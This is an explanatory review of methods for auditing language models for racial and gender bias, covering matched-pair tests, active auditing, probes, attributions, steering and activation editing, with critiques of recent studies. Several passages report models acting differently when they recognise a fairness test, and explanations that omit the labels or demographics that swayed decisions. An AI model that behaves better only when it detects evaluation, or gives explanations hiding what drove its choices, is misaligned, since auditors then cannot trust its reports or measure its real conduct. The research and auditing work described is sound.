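A model's explanation of its decisions can leave out a bias, so auditors still need to check the decisions themselves. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents grade a set of answers that all came from one model but were presented under the names of different models. The agents gave higher grades to answers labelled with more capable models, and their reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced the grades. Swapping the labels exposed this bias, although it was not a bias about race or sex.

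### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

An outcome audit could pass a model that discriminates if the model recognises that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and treats people more equally than it does in ordinary use. Emissions tests for cars have the same weakness. Matched-pair tests are especially easy to recognise because real employers rarely receive applications that are identical except for the name.

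Vohra and Ravikiran had the model rank applicants in two ways. In transparent rankings, it ranked four copies of one application, each with a name from a different racial group. In disguised rankings, it ranked four applications of differing quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every position. No single disguised prompt looked like a test of bias, but the researchers could still isolate the effect of race across all of them.

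In a later, separate session, they showed each model a request it had handled and asked what the request was for. Models identified 100% of the transparent rankings as tests of fairness or bias when the question listed possible answers, and 89% when they had to answer in their own words.

Models called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests when they chose from a list, but only 2% when they answered in their own words. The list itself was probably suggesting the answer, because models given it also called 74% of control rankings fairness tests, even though every name in those rankings came from the same group. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in measuring evaluation awareness more generally. A question that detected it well in one model could do little better than chance in another.

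A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour in response. The best evidence that recognition does change behaviour comes from Lukk's aid experiment, in which models divided $10,000 among several claimants. When the requests differed only in having names associated with different races, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also described different situations, it did so only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction. Such an average rises when allocations vary more, even if the models favour no group.

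An equal split may also be the right answer to identical requests. Lukk objects that this principle should apply however obvious the comparison is, yet the same models produced gaps between groups when the comparison was disguised. Lukk also argues that splitting equally is a habit specific to race and sex, since models seldom did so when otherwise identical requests gave different reasons for needing help. But a claimant's reason, unlike a name, is relevant to who should get aid. Vohra and Ravikiran ran a closer comparison, using identical applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked those applicants equally every time, just as they did when the names signalled different races. The models also called 89% of these rankings bias tests, so the experiment can't show whether they were being careful to avoid bias or just treating equivalent applications alike.

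This is a serious problem for transparent side-by-side audits. If a model ties every identical application, the audit doesn't show how it would treat applicants who differ, as real ones do. The problem is much smaller for audits that show one applicant at a time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, the models' responses did not describe any of the single applications as a fairness test. Disguised rankings also showed no racial gap in hiring, which is evidence against the models having a large bias that they hid only when they detected a test.

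Even a well-built audit carries some risk, because a model might react to test-like features that it doesn't name when researchers question it. Auditors can reduce this risk by using the deployed system's real prompt and altering copies of past applications, so that the test cases resemble ordinary work. They also need to check the changes they make to disguise a test. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, a change of wording seemed to lower the scores of Black-associated names by 0.32 points. The researchers then noticed that their schedule had given those names weaker applications, and when they corrected this, the effect was 0.01 points.

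### Getting more from each query

No audit can try every prompt, group and task, and outside auditors often have to pay for each query. Active auditing can cover more cases with the same number of queries by using earlier answers to choose what to ask next. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that needs only a system's inputs and outputs.

Their method starts with a large pool of examples for which the auditor knows the right answer and each person's group. The auditor sends a few to the system, then trains two small models to imitate its answers. Both must fit every answer received so far, but one makes the gap between groups as large as possible and the other as small as possible. The true gap should lie between these two values. The auditor next sends the examples on which the two models disagree most, since those answers will narrow the range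 fastest, and repeats the process until the range is narrow enough.

The researchers measured how well a system ranks positive examples above negative ones in each group, then compared the groups. They first built a toxic-comment detector that was deliberately biased against certain groups. Active auditing estimated the gap between groups to within 0.02 after an average of 144 queries, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. When GPT-4.1 mini inferred people's occupations from their biographies, active auditing needed 340 queries and balanced sampling needed 1,748. The difference was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, with 148 queries against 212.

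An auditor could use the saved queries to test more groups or languages, or to repeat the audit whenever the developer updates the model. But the method takes a lot of computing power, and its range may not contain the true gap, particularly when the small imitations differ greatly from the system under test. It also needs labelled data. If nobody has recorded which candidates in the pool are disabled, the auditor cannot detect a penalty for disability, whichever queries they choose.

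## How can an auditor measure what happens inside a model?

Researchers measure what happens inside a model in four main ways. They train probes to predict an applicant's group from the model's activations, compare how much each input contributed to decisions about different groups, look for directions in the activations that correspond to concepts, and steer the model along those directions. The same model can look biased by one method and fair by another.

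### A lender with a known mechanism

Nobody knows in advance what a real model does with information about race or sex, so it helps to start with a toy lender whose whole mechanism is one formula:

score = *c* − max(0, *g* − 3)

Here *c* is the applicant's financial strength, and *g* is an internal group signal that equals −1 for one group and +1 for the other. The lender approves scores above 1.5. Suppose every applicant has *c* = 2. Neither value of *g* is above 3, so the penalty is zero. Everyone scores 2 and gets a loan.

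If an auditor adds 5 to *g*, the signals become 4 and 6, the scores fall to 1 and −1, and the lender denies both groups. If the auditor subtracts 5, the signals become −6 and −4 and both scores stay at 2. The lender has an encoded difference. It also has a steerable one, because adding to the signal changes decisions, but not an operative one, because *g* never affects a real applicant.

The penalty could still affect loan decisions under a different prompt. If a rewritten prompt raised *g* by 3 for everyone, the signals would be 2 and 4. The first group would still score 2, but the second would score 1 and lose its loans, so the difference would be triggerable. The formula alone doesn't show whether such a prompt exists.

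### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to predict a label from another model's activations. The auditor runs labelled applications through the lender's model, saves the activation *h* at one layer, and fits

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

where *p* is the predicted probability that the applicant belongs to the second group, and the weights *w* and the constant *b* are what the auditor fits. The lender's model stays as it was. Repeating this at every layer shows where the information is easiest to read.

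A probe that works on new applications shows only that the model encodes a difference between groups. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for studying language models' internals, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a probe's high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information. For example, a probe on the toy lender would identify every applicant's group from *g*, even though *g* has no effect on anyone's loan.

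Probes can also succeed by accident. If an activation contains 4,000 numbers, a linear probe can almost always sort 3,000 training examples perfectly, even if the auditor assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The auditor therefore has to test the probe on applications left out of its training data, and can train another probe on random labels as a control. The test applications should use new names, because the probe may have memorised the names in the training data without picking up anything about race. If a linear probe fails, the model may still encode the group in a more complicated way.

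### Feature attributions

A feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, does this by revealing the inputs one at a time and recording how the expected output changes. The attribution for input *j* is

φ*ⱼ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *d* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs already revealed, *v*(*S*) is the expected output given those inputs, and the sum covers every set that leaves out *j*. The factorials average over all possible orders.

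Suppose a lender expects an applicant's score to be 50 before it knows anything about her, 60 if it knows only her income, 54 if it knows only her debts, and 58 if it knows both. Her income adds 10 when revealed first and 4 when revealed second, so its attribution is the average, 7. Her debts add 4 when revealed first and subtract 2 when revealed second, so their attribution is 1. The two attributions sum to 8, the difference between 58 and 50.

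Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, built a fairness metric called GPF_FAE from such attributions. They call a model procedurally fair if similar people in two groups get similar attributions. They pick 50 people at random from one group and match each with the most similar person in the other, then do the same in reverse, which gives 100 pairs. They compute everyone's attributions and measure the distance between the two groups' sets with a statistic that compares whole distributions, not just averages. They then shuffle the group labels many times and recompute the distance. The metric is a p-value, the proportion of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. A model passes if its p-value is above 0.05.

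The researchers tested the metric on small neural networks trained on nine datasets. Networks they built to be fair scored at least 0.94 on eight of the nine, and networks they built to be unfair scored 0.012 or less. An ordinary network trained on COMPAS records passed with 0.619, even though its predicted reoffending rates for Black defendants and everyone else differed by 24 percentage points. It gave similar defendants similar attributions, so the gap probably came mostly from differences between the two groups' records.

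The reverse can happen too. In *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), the same team found that training a model to give equal outcomes on biased data made its attributions favour the disadvantaged group, which offset the bias in the data.

A p-value is a poor measure of how fair a process is, because it depends on the sample size as well as the size of the difference. The deliberately unfair networks became easier to detect as the researchers added pairs, so an auditor who wanted a model to pass could use fewer. Poor matches, on the other hand, can make a fair model look less fair. On a German credit dataset, a network built to be fair scored only 0.525 when the researchers had 200 records to match from, and 0.708 when they had 1,000. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard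 (2026) also warn that the matching may be confounded. For example, even the closest available matches might have systematically lower incomes in one group.

Integrated gradients, another attribution method, uses the model's internal gradients:

IG*ⱼ* = (*xⱼ* − *x′ⱼ*) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) / ∂*xⱼ* dα

Here *f* is the model's output, *x* is the application and *x′* is a baseline, such as an average application. The method moves from the baseline to the application in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to input *j* along the way. In *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026), Popoola and Sheppard use this method to avoid matching. They explain each decision twice, once against each group's average member with the same true outcome, and measure how much the two explanations differ.

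This replaces one confounder with another. In a linear model, each attribution is the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the baseline. A lender that applied the same weights for income and debt to everyone would therefore generally show a gap in attributions between groups with different average incomes. An auditor cannot tell from this measure whether a gap comes from the model treating groups unequally or from inequality among the applicants.

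SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so an auditor using it is still auditing outcomes. Popoola and Sheppard argue in their survey that no such method can certify a fair process, because a developer could build a model that behaves fairly on every input the auditor tries and unfairly on others. Their argument is sound, but access to gradients doesn't fully solve the problem, since a gradient also describes the model's behaviour only near the inputs tested. In the toy lender, the gradient with respect to *g* is zero for both groups. Attributions would correctly show that *g* plays no part in current decisions, but would miss the penalty that starts at 3.

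### Is this procedural fairness?

Researchers often call these measurements "procedural fairness", a term with an older meaning in law. In 2018, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues defined a model's process fairness as the share of people who consider all its inputs fair. Xiang and Raji objected in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019) that such work uses the term too narrowly. In law, procedural justice concerns the institution that makes the decision, including how it supervises its decision-makers, whether people can contest a result, and whether anyone exercised due diligence. Xiang and Raji argue that auditors should examine the system around an algorithm before the algorithm's details.

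Xiang and Raji's objection also applies to GPF_FAE, which came later, because Wang, Huang and colleagues define procedural fairness as a property of the model's internal logic. A bank could pass their test and still give rejected applicants no reasons and no appeal. Xiang and Raji are right that "procedural fairness" is the wrong label, but the measurement can still be useful, because an applicant who appeals may well want to know whether the model gave her income the same weight it would have given a white applicant's.

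### Concept directions

The simplest way to find a concept direction is the difference in means:

*v* = (average *h* for group 1) − (average *h* for group 0)

If the averages at some layer are (3, 1) and (1, 1), subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. In the toy lender, *v* is 1 − (−1) = 2. With matched pairs, the applicants' finances cancel out in the subtraction, as they did when Tripathy and Buckmann compared Gemma's activations for different names.

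This calculation is closely related to probing. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) cites a proof that making the groups' average activations identical prevents any linear classifier from recovering the attribute. A difference in means and a successful linear probe are therefore nearly the same finding, and an auditor should not count them as independent evidence.

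A direction reflects every difference between the two sets of text, whether or not the auditor intended it. For one race direction, Cyberey and colleagues compared text in African American Language, a dialect, with equivalents in White Mainstream English. The two sets may differ in formality as well as in what they suggest about the writer's race. For gender, the researchers used sentences that ChatGPT had written to express stereotypes. They wanted the direction to include these associations because a model may infer sex from traits or occupations. But if the direction also represents caution, for example, steering along it changes something that a lender may legitimately consider.

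Their method tries to reduce the contamination by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts, then giving more weight to texts that the model strongly associates with one sex, based on its output probabilities. The result is still a single direction in activation space. The researchers acknowledge that models represent some concepts in several dimensions, which one direction cannot capture, and they call their one-dimensional treatment of race and gender a gross simplification.

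### Steering

Steering replaces the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets how far to move. A probe shows only that group information is present, while steering is an experiment, so if the output changes, the intervention caused it. But the intervention may not resemble anything that happens in normal use. In the toy lender, adding 5 moves the signal 2.5 times the distance between the groups. Denials begin only when *g* reaches 3.5, and no applicant's signal is above 1.

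An auditor can also use a concept direction to remove information. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* describes setting each activation's position along the direction to a fixed value, such as the midpoint between the two groups. In the toy lender, this makes *g* 0 for everyone, and all the scores stay at 2.

| What the auditor does to the toy lender | Result | What a positive result would establish |
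|---|---|---|
| Trains a probe | Identifies every applicant's group | An encoded difference |
| Computes attributions for *g* | Zero for everyone | An operative difference |
| Computes the difference in means | 2 | An encoded difference |
| Sets *g* to the midpoint | No change | An operative difference |
| Adds 5 to *g* | Denies everyone | A steerable difference |
| Subtracts 5 from *g* | No change | A steerable difference |

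Moving activations to the midpoint better tests whether a model currently relies on a group signal, because it keeps *g* within the range that real applicants produce. Amplifying the signal is better for finding hidden sensitivities that a new prompt might expose. Neither is conclusive in a real model. Even if erasing one direction has no effect, the model may still be using information about the applicant's race from another direction.

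### A steering audit in six steps

Cyberey and colleagues turned steering into a complete audit procedure. The auditor first describes how an organisation will use the model, and then sets requirements for the model. One requirement might be that an applicant's sex should not affect her predicted credit risk. Another might be that a model *should* respond to a student's grades. The auditor then writes test applications that leave out the protected attribute.

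In the fourth step, the auditor finds a concept direction and decides how large one unit of steering should be. In the fifth, the auditor removes whatever gender signal the application already carries and adds a controlled amount:

*h*° = *h* − [(*h* − *h̄*₀) · *v̂*] *v̂*

*h′* = *h*° + λ*k v̂*

Here *v̂* is the concept direction scaled to length one, and *h̄*₀ is the average activation for neutral texts. The first line moves the activation to a point that is neither masculine nor feminine along this direction. The second line moves it away from that point as λ goes from −1 (masculine) to +1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.

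The constant *k* sets the size of one unit of λ. The researchers calculate it from a separate set of texts by dividing the texts' spread along the direction by the spread of the model's association scores, which are higher for more feminine texts. Suppose the texts range from −6 to 6 along the direction and their association scores from −0.8 to 0.8. Then *k* is 12/1.6 = 7.5, so λ = 1 moves an activation slightly beyond the most feminine texts. If the scores ranged only from −0.2 to 0.2, *k* would be 30, and λ = 1 would be five times as far out as those texts. The auditor should therefore check where real applications fall on the scale before treating −1 to +1 as a normal range.

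In the sixth step, the auditor fits a straight line to the outputs and calls its slope the model's sensitivity, *S*. The model passes the invariance test if |*S*| ≤ ε, where ε is the largest slope the auditor considers negligible. Here are some invented results, using five values of λ for brevity:

| λ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of "bad risk" | 46% | 43% | 41% | 38% | 37% |

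Because the values of λ average zero, the slope is Σλ*y*/Σλ², where *y* is the probability. This comes to −11.5/2.5, or −4.6 percentage points per unit. The model fails if ε is 1 and passes if ε is 5.

A straight-line fit can miss an effect completely. If the five probabilities were 45, 41, 40, 41 and 45%, the slope would be zero, even though steering in either direction raised the predicted risk. Opposite effects on different applicants can also cancel out when averaged.

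How the auditor scales the direction matters just as much, because the same lender could pass at one scale and fail at another. If λ = ±1 corresponded to *g* = ±1 in the toy lender, the slope of its scores would be zero. If λ = ±1 corresponded to *g* = ±5, the last two of the eleven scores would fall to 1 and 0, and the slope would be −0.64.

### What the steering audits found

The researchers audited open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four simulated tasks. In college admissions and medical questions, both steering and ordinary matched tests mostly showed differences of about 1 percentage point or less. This is evidence that steering doesn't find a large bias in every task.

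Credit scoring gave a different result. When the application stated the applicant's sex, Llama 3.1 gave women an average probability of "bad risk" 0.69 points lower than men. The steering slope was −5.11, and it was −4.82 when the gender direction came from another dataset.

The largest steering effect was in a simulated trial, where the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on something the defendant had said in one of two dialects. The researchers ran two outside tests, changing the dialect in one and stating the speaker's race in the other. They also steered each model with two race directions, one from the dialect texts and one from texts by people writing as themselves or in the persona of another race. Positive numbers in the table mean more convictions for Black speakers in the outside tests, and more convictions as the model's representation becomes more Black in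 the steering tests.

| Model | Dialect changed (points) | Race stated (points) | Steering, dialect texts (points per unit) | Steering, identity texts (points per unit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Cyberey and colleagues emphasise that the two steering scores always agree in direction, whereas the outside tests can disagree. For Saul-7B, a model adapted for legal text, one outside test suggests a small bias against Black speakers and the other a large bias in their favour. This is a fair objection to relying on a single outside test. The researchers think the outside tests probably conflict because the models often associate a dialect sentence with a different group from the one in its label.

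But agreement between two steering scores is weaker evidence when the two directions are similar. For the first three models, the two race directions had cosine similarities between 0.68 and 0.84, where 1 means identical, so the researchers made similar changes both times. Saul-7B's directions were less alike and came from different layers, and one score was more than four times the other. With ε set at 5, Saul-7B would fail with one dataset and pass with the other.

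Steering also had the opposite effect from the stated-race test in all four models. The models convicted less often when a prompt said "a Black man", but more often when steered towards their representation of Black speakers. Perhaps developers have trained the models to be careful when a prompt mentions race, and steering bypasses that training. Without a test of this explanation, an auditor could not use the steering score to predict how a model would treat a defendant whose race appeared in the file.

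### How valid are the scores?

The gap between 0.69 and 5.11 in Llama 3.1's credit scores arises partly because the two figures use different units. The first compares two versions of an application, while the second is the change per unit of λ, which spans two units from masculine to feminine. Steering across that full range would therefore change the average probability by about 10 points. If the response is linear, stating the applicant's sex had the same effect as moving λ by 0.69/5.11, or about 0.14 units, which is 7% of the range the researchers steered across.

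To test whether ordinary text could produce a larger effect, the researchers added first names to the credit applications and removed any direct statement of sex. They used US birth records to calculate the share of babies with each name who were girls. Names with a higher share of girls lay further towards the feminine end of the models' gender directions, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82, so the directions seem to track gender.

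| Model | Sex stated | Names at least 90% one sex | Names used by one sex only | Steering slopes, two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −0.69 | −1.26 | −4.26 | −5.11, −4.82 |
| Ministral | −1.16 | −1.02 | −2.94 | −2.36, −0.93 |
| Fin-Llama3 | 1.10 | −0.44 | −1.84 | −3.66, −2.15 |

(Two of the paper's tables contradict each other on Qwen2.5, so it is not shown here.)

The best evidence for steering comes from Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance. The model appeared biased against women when applications stated the applicant's sex, but against men when names signalled it. Steering also suggested a bias against men. An auditor who had tested only with stated sex would have got the direction of the bias wrong for applications that signal sex through names.

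The evidence on the size of the effect is less convincing. The gap approached the steering slope only with names used exclusively by one sex. Adding names that were at least 90% male or female cut Llama 3.1's gap from 4.26 points to 1.26, although most readers would still clearly recognize such names as male or female. Names that parents never give to the other sex may be less common, or may differ in the ethnicity or age they suggest, so some of the 4.26 points may not be due to gender. The researchers could have tested this by matching male and female names on those characteristics.

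The names test, also an outcome audit, shows that an outside tester with better inputs could have found much of what steering revealed. For an auditor with access to the weights, steering may be useful mainly for showing where to look. Realistic matched pairs can then confirm or reject the result.

As the other validity check, the researchers tested whether steering disturbed the model's use of financial information. They calculated a Sobol' index for each input, Var(E[*y* | *xᵢ*])/Var(*y*), which is the share of the variation in the output that the input explains on its own. For Llama 3.1, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any sign of the applicant's sex and 0.34 under steering. Steering changed the indices of each model's five most important inputs by at most 0.01, while stating the applicant's sex changed them by up to 0.02 and adding names changed them by up to 0.07.

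This is good evidence that steering did not scramble the applications, but it can't show that the direction represents only gender. Suppose the direction also contained some "caution", and steering along it lowered everyone's predicted risk by 5 points. The variation between applicants would stay the same, and so would every Sobol' index. The check also covered only the feminine half of the steering range. A stronger control would be to steer the model by the same amount along an unrelated direction, such as formality. If the predictions changed as much, the auditor would have little reason to call the original effect gender bias.

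## Do models with equal outputs still process groups differently?

Several open models do process groups differently, in the sense that their activations differ between groups that get the same decisions. Whether these differences are suppressed prejudices that could resurface is much less certain. Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage experiment is the most direct evidence that they are, but its steering results have other possible explanations. Hiring tests give better evidence, because ordinary details in a prompt were enough to produce gaps between groups.

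### The mortgage experiment

Tripathy and Buckmann used 15 white-associated and 15 Black-associated names in their 1,500 pairs. Along with approval rates, which were nearly equal, they compared Gemma 3's confidence, measured as its score for "approve" minus its score for "deny". They found no significant difference in confidence between the groups, although this measure could have revealed a racial penalty too small to change decisions.

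Inside the model, the average difference between the groups reached a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying a racial signal, and the drop as a safeguard that suppresses it just before the model answers.

Both interpretations are doubtful, because the difference grew only about as fast as the activations themselves. It was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Relative size matters more here than absolute size, because each layer rescales its input before using it.

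The final drop may also come from rescaling. The standard software for running Gemma normalises the last layer's activations before returning them, which would shrink the racial difference along with everything else. The activations for the two applications in a pair became slightly less similar in direction, whereas they should have become more similar if the model had removed the difference.

For the steering test, the researchers used 100 pairs in which Gemma had approved 32 applicants with white-associated names and 31 with Black-associated names. They multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 and added it to the activations for the 32 approved applicants with white-associated names, one layer at a time. The near-total switch to denials described earlier occurred at a multiplier of 40 in layers 18 to 24, while steering in the early and late layers changed few decisions. Steering the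 activations for applicants Gemma had denied produced few approvals in either direction.

The difference was largest in the late layers, but steering there had little effect. To investigate, Tripathy and Buckmann took the average differences from layers 40 to 46 and added them at layer 24. Adding layer 46's difference at ten times its size flipped all 32 approvals. They concluded that the model keeps strengthening a signal that could change its decisions, but that its later layers do not use it.

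As a placebo test, the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average difference vectors were much shorter, and steering with them flipped far fewer approvals. The researchers also found equal decisions across groups and a growing internal difference in Qwen2.5. Steering flipped decisions in that model too, but it worked best on applicants with Black-associated names and in later layers.

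### Other explanations for the flipped decisions

One copy of the average difference is about 1% of an activation's size, so 40 copies add about 40%. Replacing a white-associated name with a Black-associated one moves the activation by about one copy on average, and this had no average effect on approvals in the matched pairs. Even the smallest dose was five copies. A penalty like the toy lender's, which starts only beyond the range of real applicants, would produce the same pattern. But some applicants may lie several copies from the average, which the researchers could check by measuring where each of the 3,000 applications falls along the direction.

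The flips also went towards denial, which was already Gemma's answer for about 73% of applications. If a strong disturbance makes the model fall back on its usual answer, approvals will become denials and denials will stay denials, whatever the disturbance represents. Tripathy and Buckmann emphasise the contrast between approved white applicants steered towards Black names and denied Black applicants steered towards white names. These groups differ in both steering direction and starting decision, so comparing them cannot separate racial bias from a general tendency to deny.

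A better comparison is with approved applicants who have Black-associated names, steered equally far towards white names. If they mostly kept their approvals, the direction of steering would matter and this objection would be much weaker. The researchers included this test, but their account of it is unclear because they describe these applicants as starting with approvals in the design and with denials in the discussion of the results.

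The cross-layer and placebo tests share another problem, which is that Tripathy and Buckmann's formula multiplies each average difference without first adjusting its length. Suppose layer 46's difference is ten times as long as layer 24's. Multiplying it by ten would then make it as long as 100 times layer 24's difference, or about as large as the whole activation. It would not be surprising if a change that large altered the model's answer.

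The placebo test is biased in the opposite direction. A shorter difference shifts the model less, so it should flip fewer decisions even if its direction is irrelevant. The lengths are still evidence that Gemma encodes something that distinguishes the two sets of names, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers formed the placebo pairs. If they drew both names in each pair from the same 15, the two averages would include the same names and nearly cancel out.

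Large interventions can also stop a model from doing its task. In Llama 3.1, at the layers where steering had an effect, "A" and "B" together received less than half of the probability. The experiment recorded whichever of the two was more likely, so it could count a flip even when the model's most likely answer was neither. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) reports a similar breakdown after altering individual neurons in Qwen2.5 to change its guesses about patients' race. The model always gave a usable answer at the weakest setting, but 63% of its answers were "Unknown" at a setting four times as strong.

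It is also unclear whether the average difference represents race. Tripathy and Buckmann looked for a racial feature using sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often interpret a feature by reading the text that activates it. At four layers, Tripathy and Buckmann ranked features by how strongly each varied with the applicant's race after controlling for the other details on the application. None of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning.

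The researchers suggest that race is spread across many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features were too small to isolate it. The average difference may also mix race with other properties of the names, such as how common they are.

The researchers' automated search for damaging prompts avoids the problem of oversized steering, as does their fine-tuning test, in which a small amount of training made the model discriminate consistently. But both methods were explicitly designed to lower approvals for Black-associated names. They show that Gemma can tell the names apart and can be made to use the distinction. To show that it was already biased against Black applicants, the researchers would have to try equally hard to turn it against white-associated names, or against names with an arbitrary property such as an even number of letters. If those attacks worked just as well,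 the vulnerability would not be specific to race.

The following controls would help to settle what the steering experiment found.

| Control | Evidence for a hidden racial bias | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Steer the 32 approved applicants equally far in random directions | Few flips | About as many flips |
| Steer the same applicants equally far *away* from Black names | They keep their approvals | They also become denials |
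| Give the placebo and late-layer differences the same length as layer 24's | The placebo remains weak and the late-layer difference remains strong | The contrasts disappear |
| Start at one copy and record changes in confidence | Confidence shifts within the range of real applicants | It shifts only far outside that range |
| Shuffle all 30 names into two mixed groups many times | The racial split nearly always gives the longest difference | Mixed groups often differ as much |
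| Remove the direction, then rerun the damaging prompts | The racial gap shrinks | The gap remains |

The last control would be the most useful to a bank, because lenders rewrite prompts but don't add 40 copies of a direction to a model's activations. If removing the direction also removed the gap that a bad prompt creates, the internal measurement would have identified a real weakness.

### Hidden associations with competence and gender

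In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a more specific kind of internal bias. They compared activations for statements by experts, such as someone who has studied a topic for years, with activations for statements by beginners. They used the average difference as an expertise direction and a user's position along it as an expertise score.

They then asked three small open models 2,000 work-related questions covering 20 occupations. After each question, the user mentioned a characteristic, such as being a woman, Hispanic or on a low income. The researchers recorded the expertise score and the reading level of the model's answer. Steering towards expertise made the answers harder to read, so the direction affected behaviour. Giving the user a relevant occupation raised the score, as it should.

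In the main text, Fuentes and Mueller write that race and gender changed the models' expertise scores but mostly did not change the reading level. One model gave higher scores to white and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users. However, the caption of the chart showing both measures reads, "We do not observe significant differences between gender and race demographics." The caption may refer only to reading levels, which would resolve the contradiction, but as written it undercuts the paper's main claim.

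Their hiring experiment has the same problem, and the charitable reading doesn't work there. The models assessed 111 résumés, each with names signalling four combinations of race and gender. In the main text, the researchers conclude that internal signals differed between groups while hiring rates did not, but in the appendix they report no significant differences between groups in either hiring rates or expertise scores.

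A moderate gap between groups could have gone undetected in the hiring data. The 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 hired between 76.6% and 80.2% of each group, with margins of error of about 8 points. Its expertise scores were also nearly the same for the candidates it hired (67.46 on average) and those it rejected (67.09). In Llama 3, rejected candidates often scored higher than hired ones.

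The paper's strongest evidence of bias concerns income. The models gave low-income users simpler answers, which an outcome audit could detect. The paper's claim of a hidden racial or gender bias needs a clearer statistical analysis.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, measured expressed and encoded bias on the same sentences. They gave three open models neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and counted how often the continuation described a woman or a man. An occupation's score was the number of female continuations minus the number of male ones, divided by the total number of continuations. If 60 of 100 continuations described a woman, 20 a man and 20 neither, the score would be 0.4.

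For the internal measure, they calculated each occupation's position along a gender direction. They compared the spread of these positions with the spread along 200 random directions, and treated it as meaningful only if it fell outside the middle 95% of the random results. The mortgage experiment needs a similar baseline.

Occupations with more feminine activations tended to get more female continuations. Earlier studies had found only weak or inconsistent links between encoded and expressed bias, perhaps because they measured the two with different prompts. Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. The expressed bias fell, but the internal associations were still measurable. Stereotypes returned when the researchers asked for descriptions in the style of the 1950s, including that era's gender roles. Experiments in which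 they removed the gender direction suggest that the surviving associations helped bring the stereotypes back.

Asking for stereotypes is a weak test of unfairness, since a model that knows some history should be able to supply them. It is more worrying that the improvement did not always carry over to writing stories, where nobody had asked for gender roles. An outcome audit could have found that too if it included stories as well as multiple-choice questions.

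Asking a model to reason step by step does not reliably reduce bias either. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* that step-by-step reasoning evened out the behaviour of some attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text. But gender bias remained in the models' hidden representations, and the gap in their outputs did not consistently shrink.

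A model's internal associations can even contradict its outputs. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examines models that process images and text. When a worker's gender was unclear, the models encoded florists, nurses and preschool teachers as female, yet some or most of them answered "male" when forced to choose. The researchers never observed the reverse. Erasing the female association would not obviously correct the tendency to answer "male".

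### When ordinary context opens a gap

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked models to screen real résumés with names that signalled race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With short, simple prompts, the racial gaps in the open models were about 2 percentage points or less.

The researchers then added details that an employer might well include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates grew to as much as 12 points. The racial gap for Mistral Small, an open French model, grew from 2 points to 11. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, as did most gaps in the 2026 hiring audits.

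The racial gaps were hard to predict. With a description of Meta's culture in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also limited selection to the top 10%. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company's language about diversity was the cause, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted it.

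The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female candidates for interviews at a rate 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Its decision changed with the candidate's race or gender on 63 résumés, and researchers found no mention of either in its reasoning for them.

Next they edited the open models' activations. They found race and gender directions using a separate set of invented decisions, then moved the activations to the midpoint between the groups at every layer and token. After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a college affiliation rather than a name signalled race.

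Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The average acceptance rate in the simple tests changed by at most 1.8 points.

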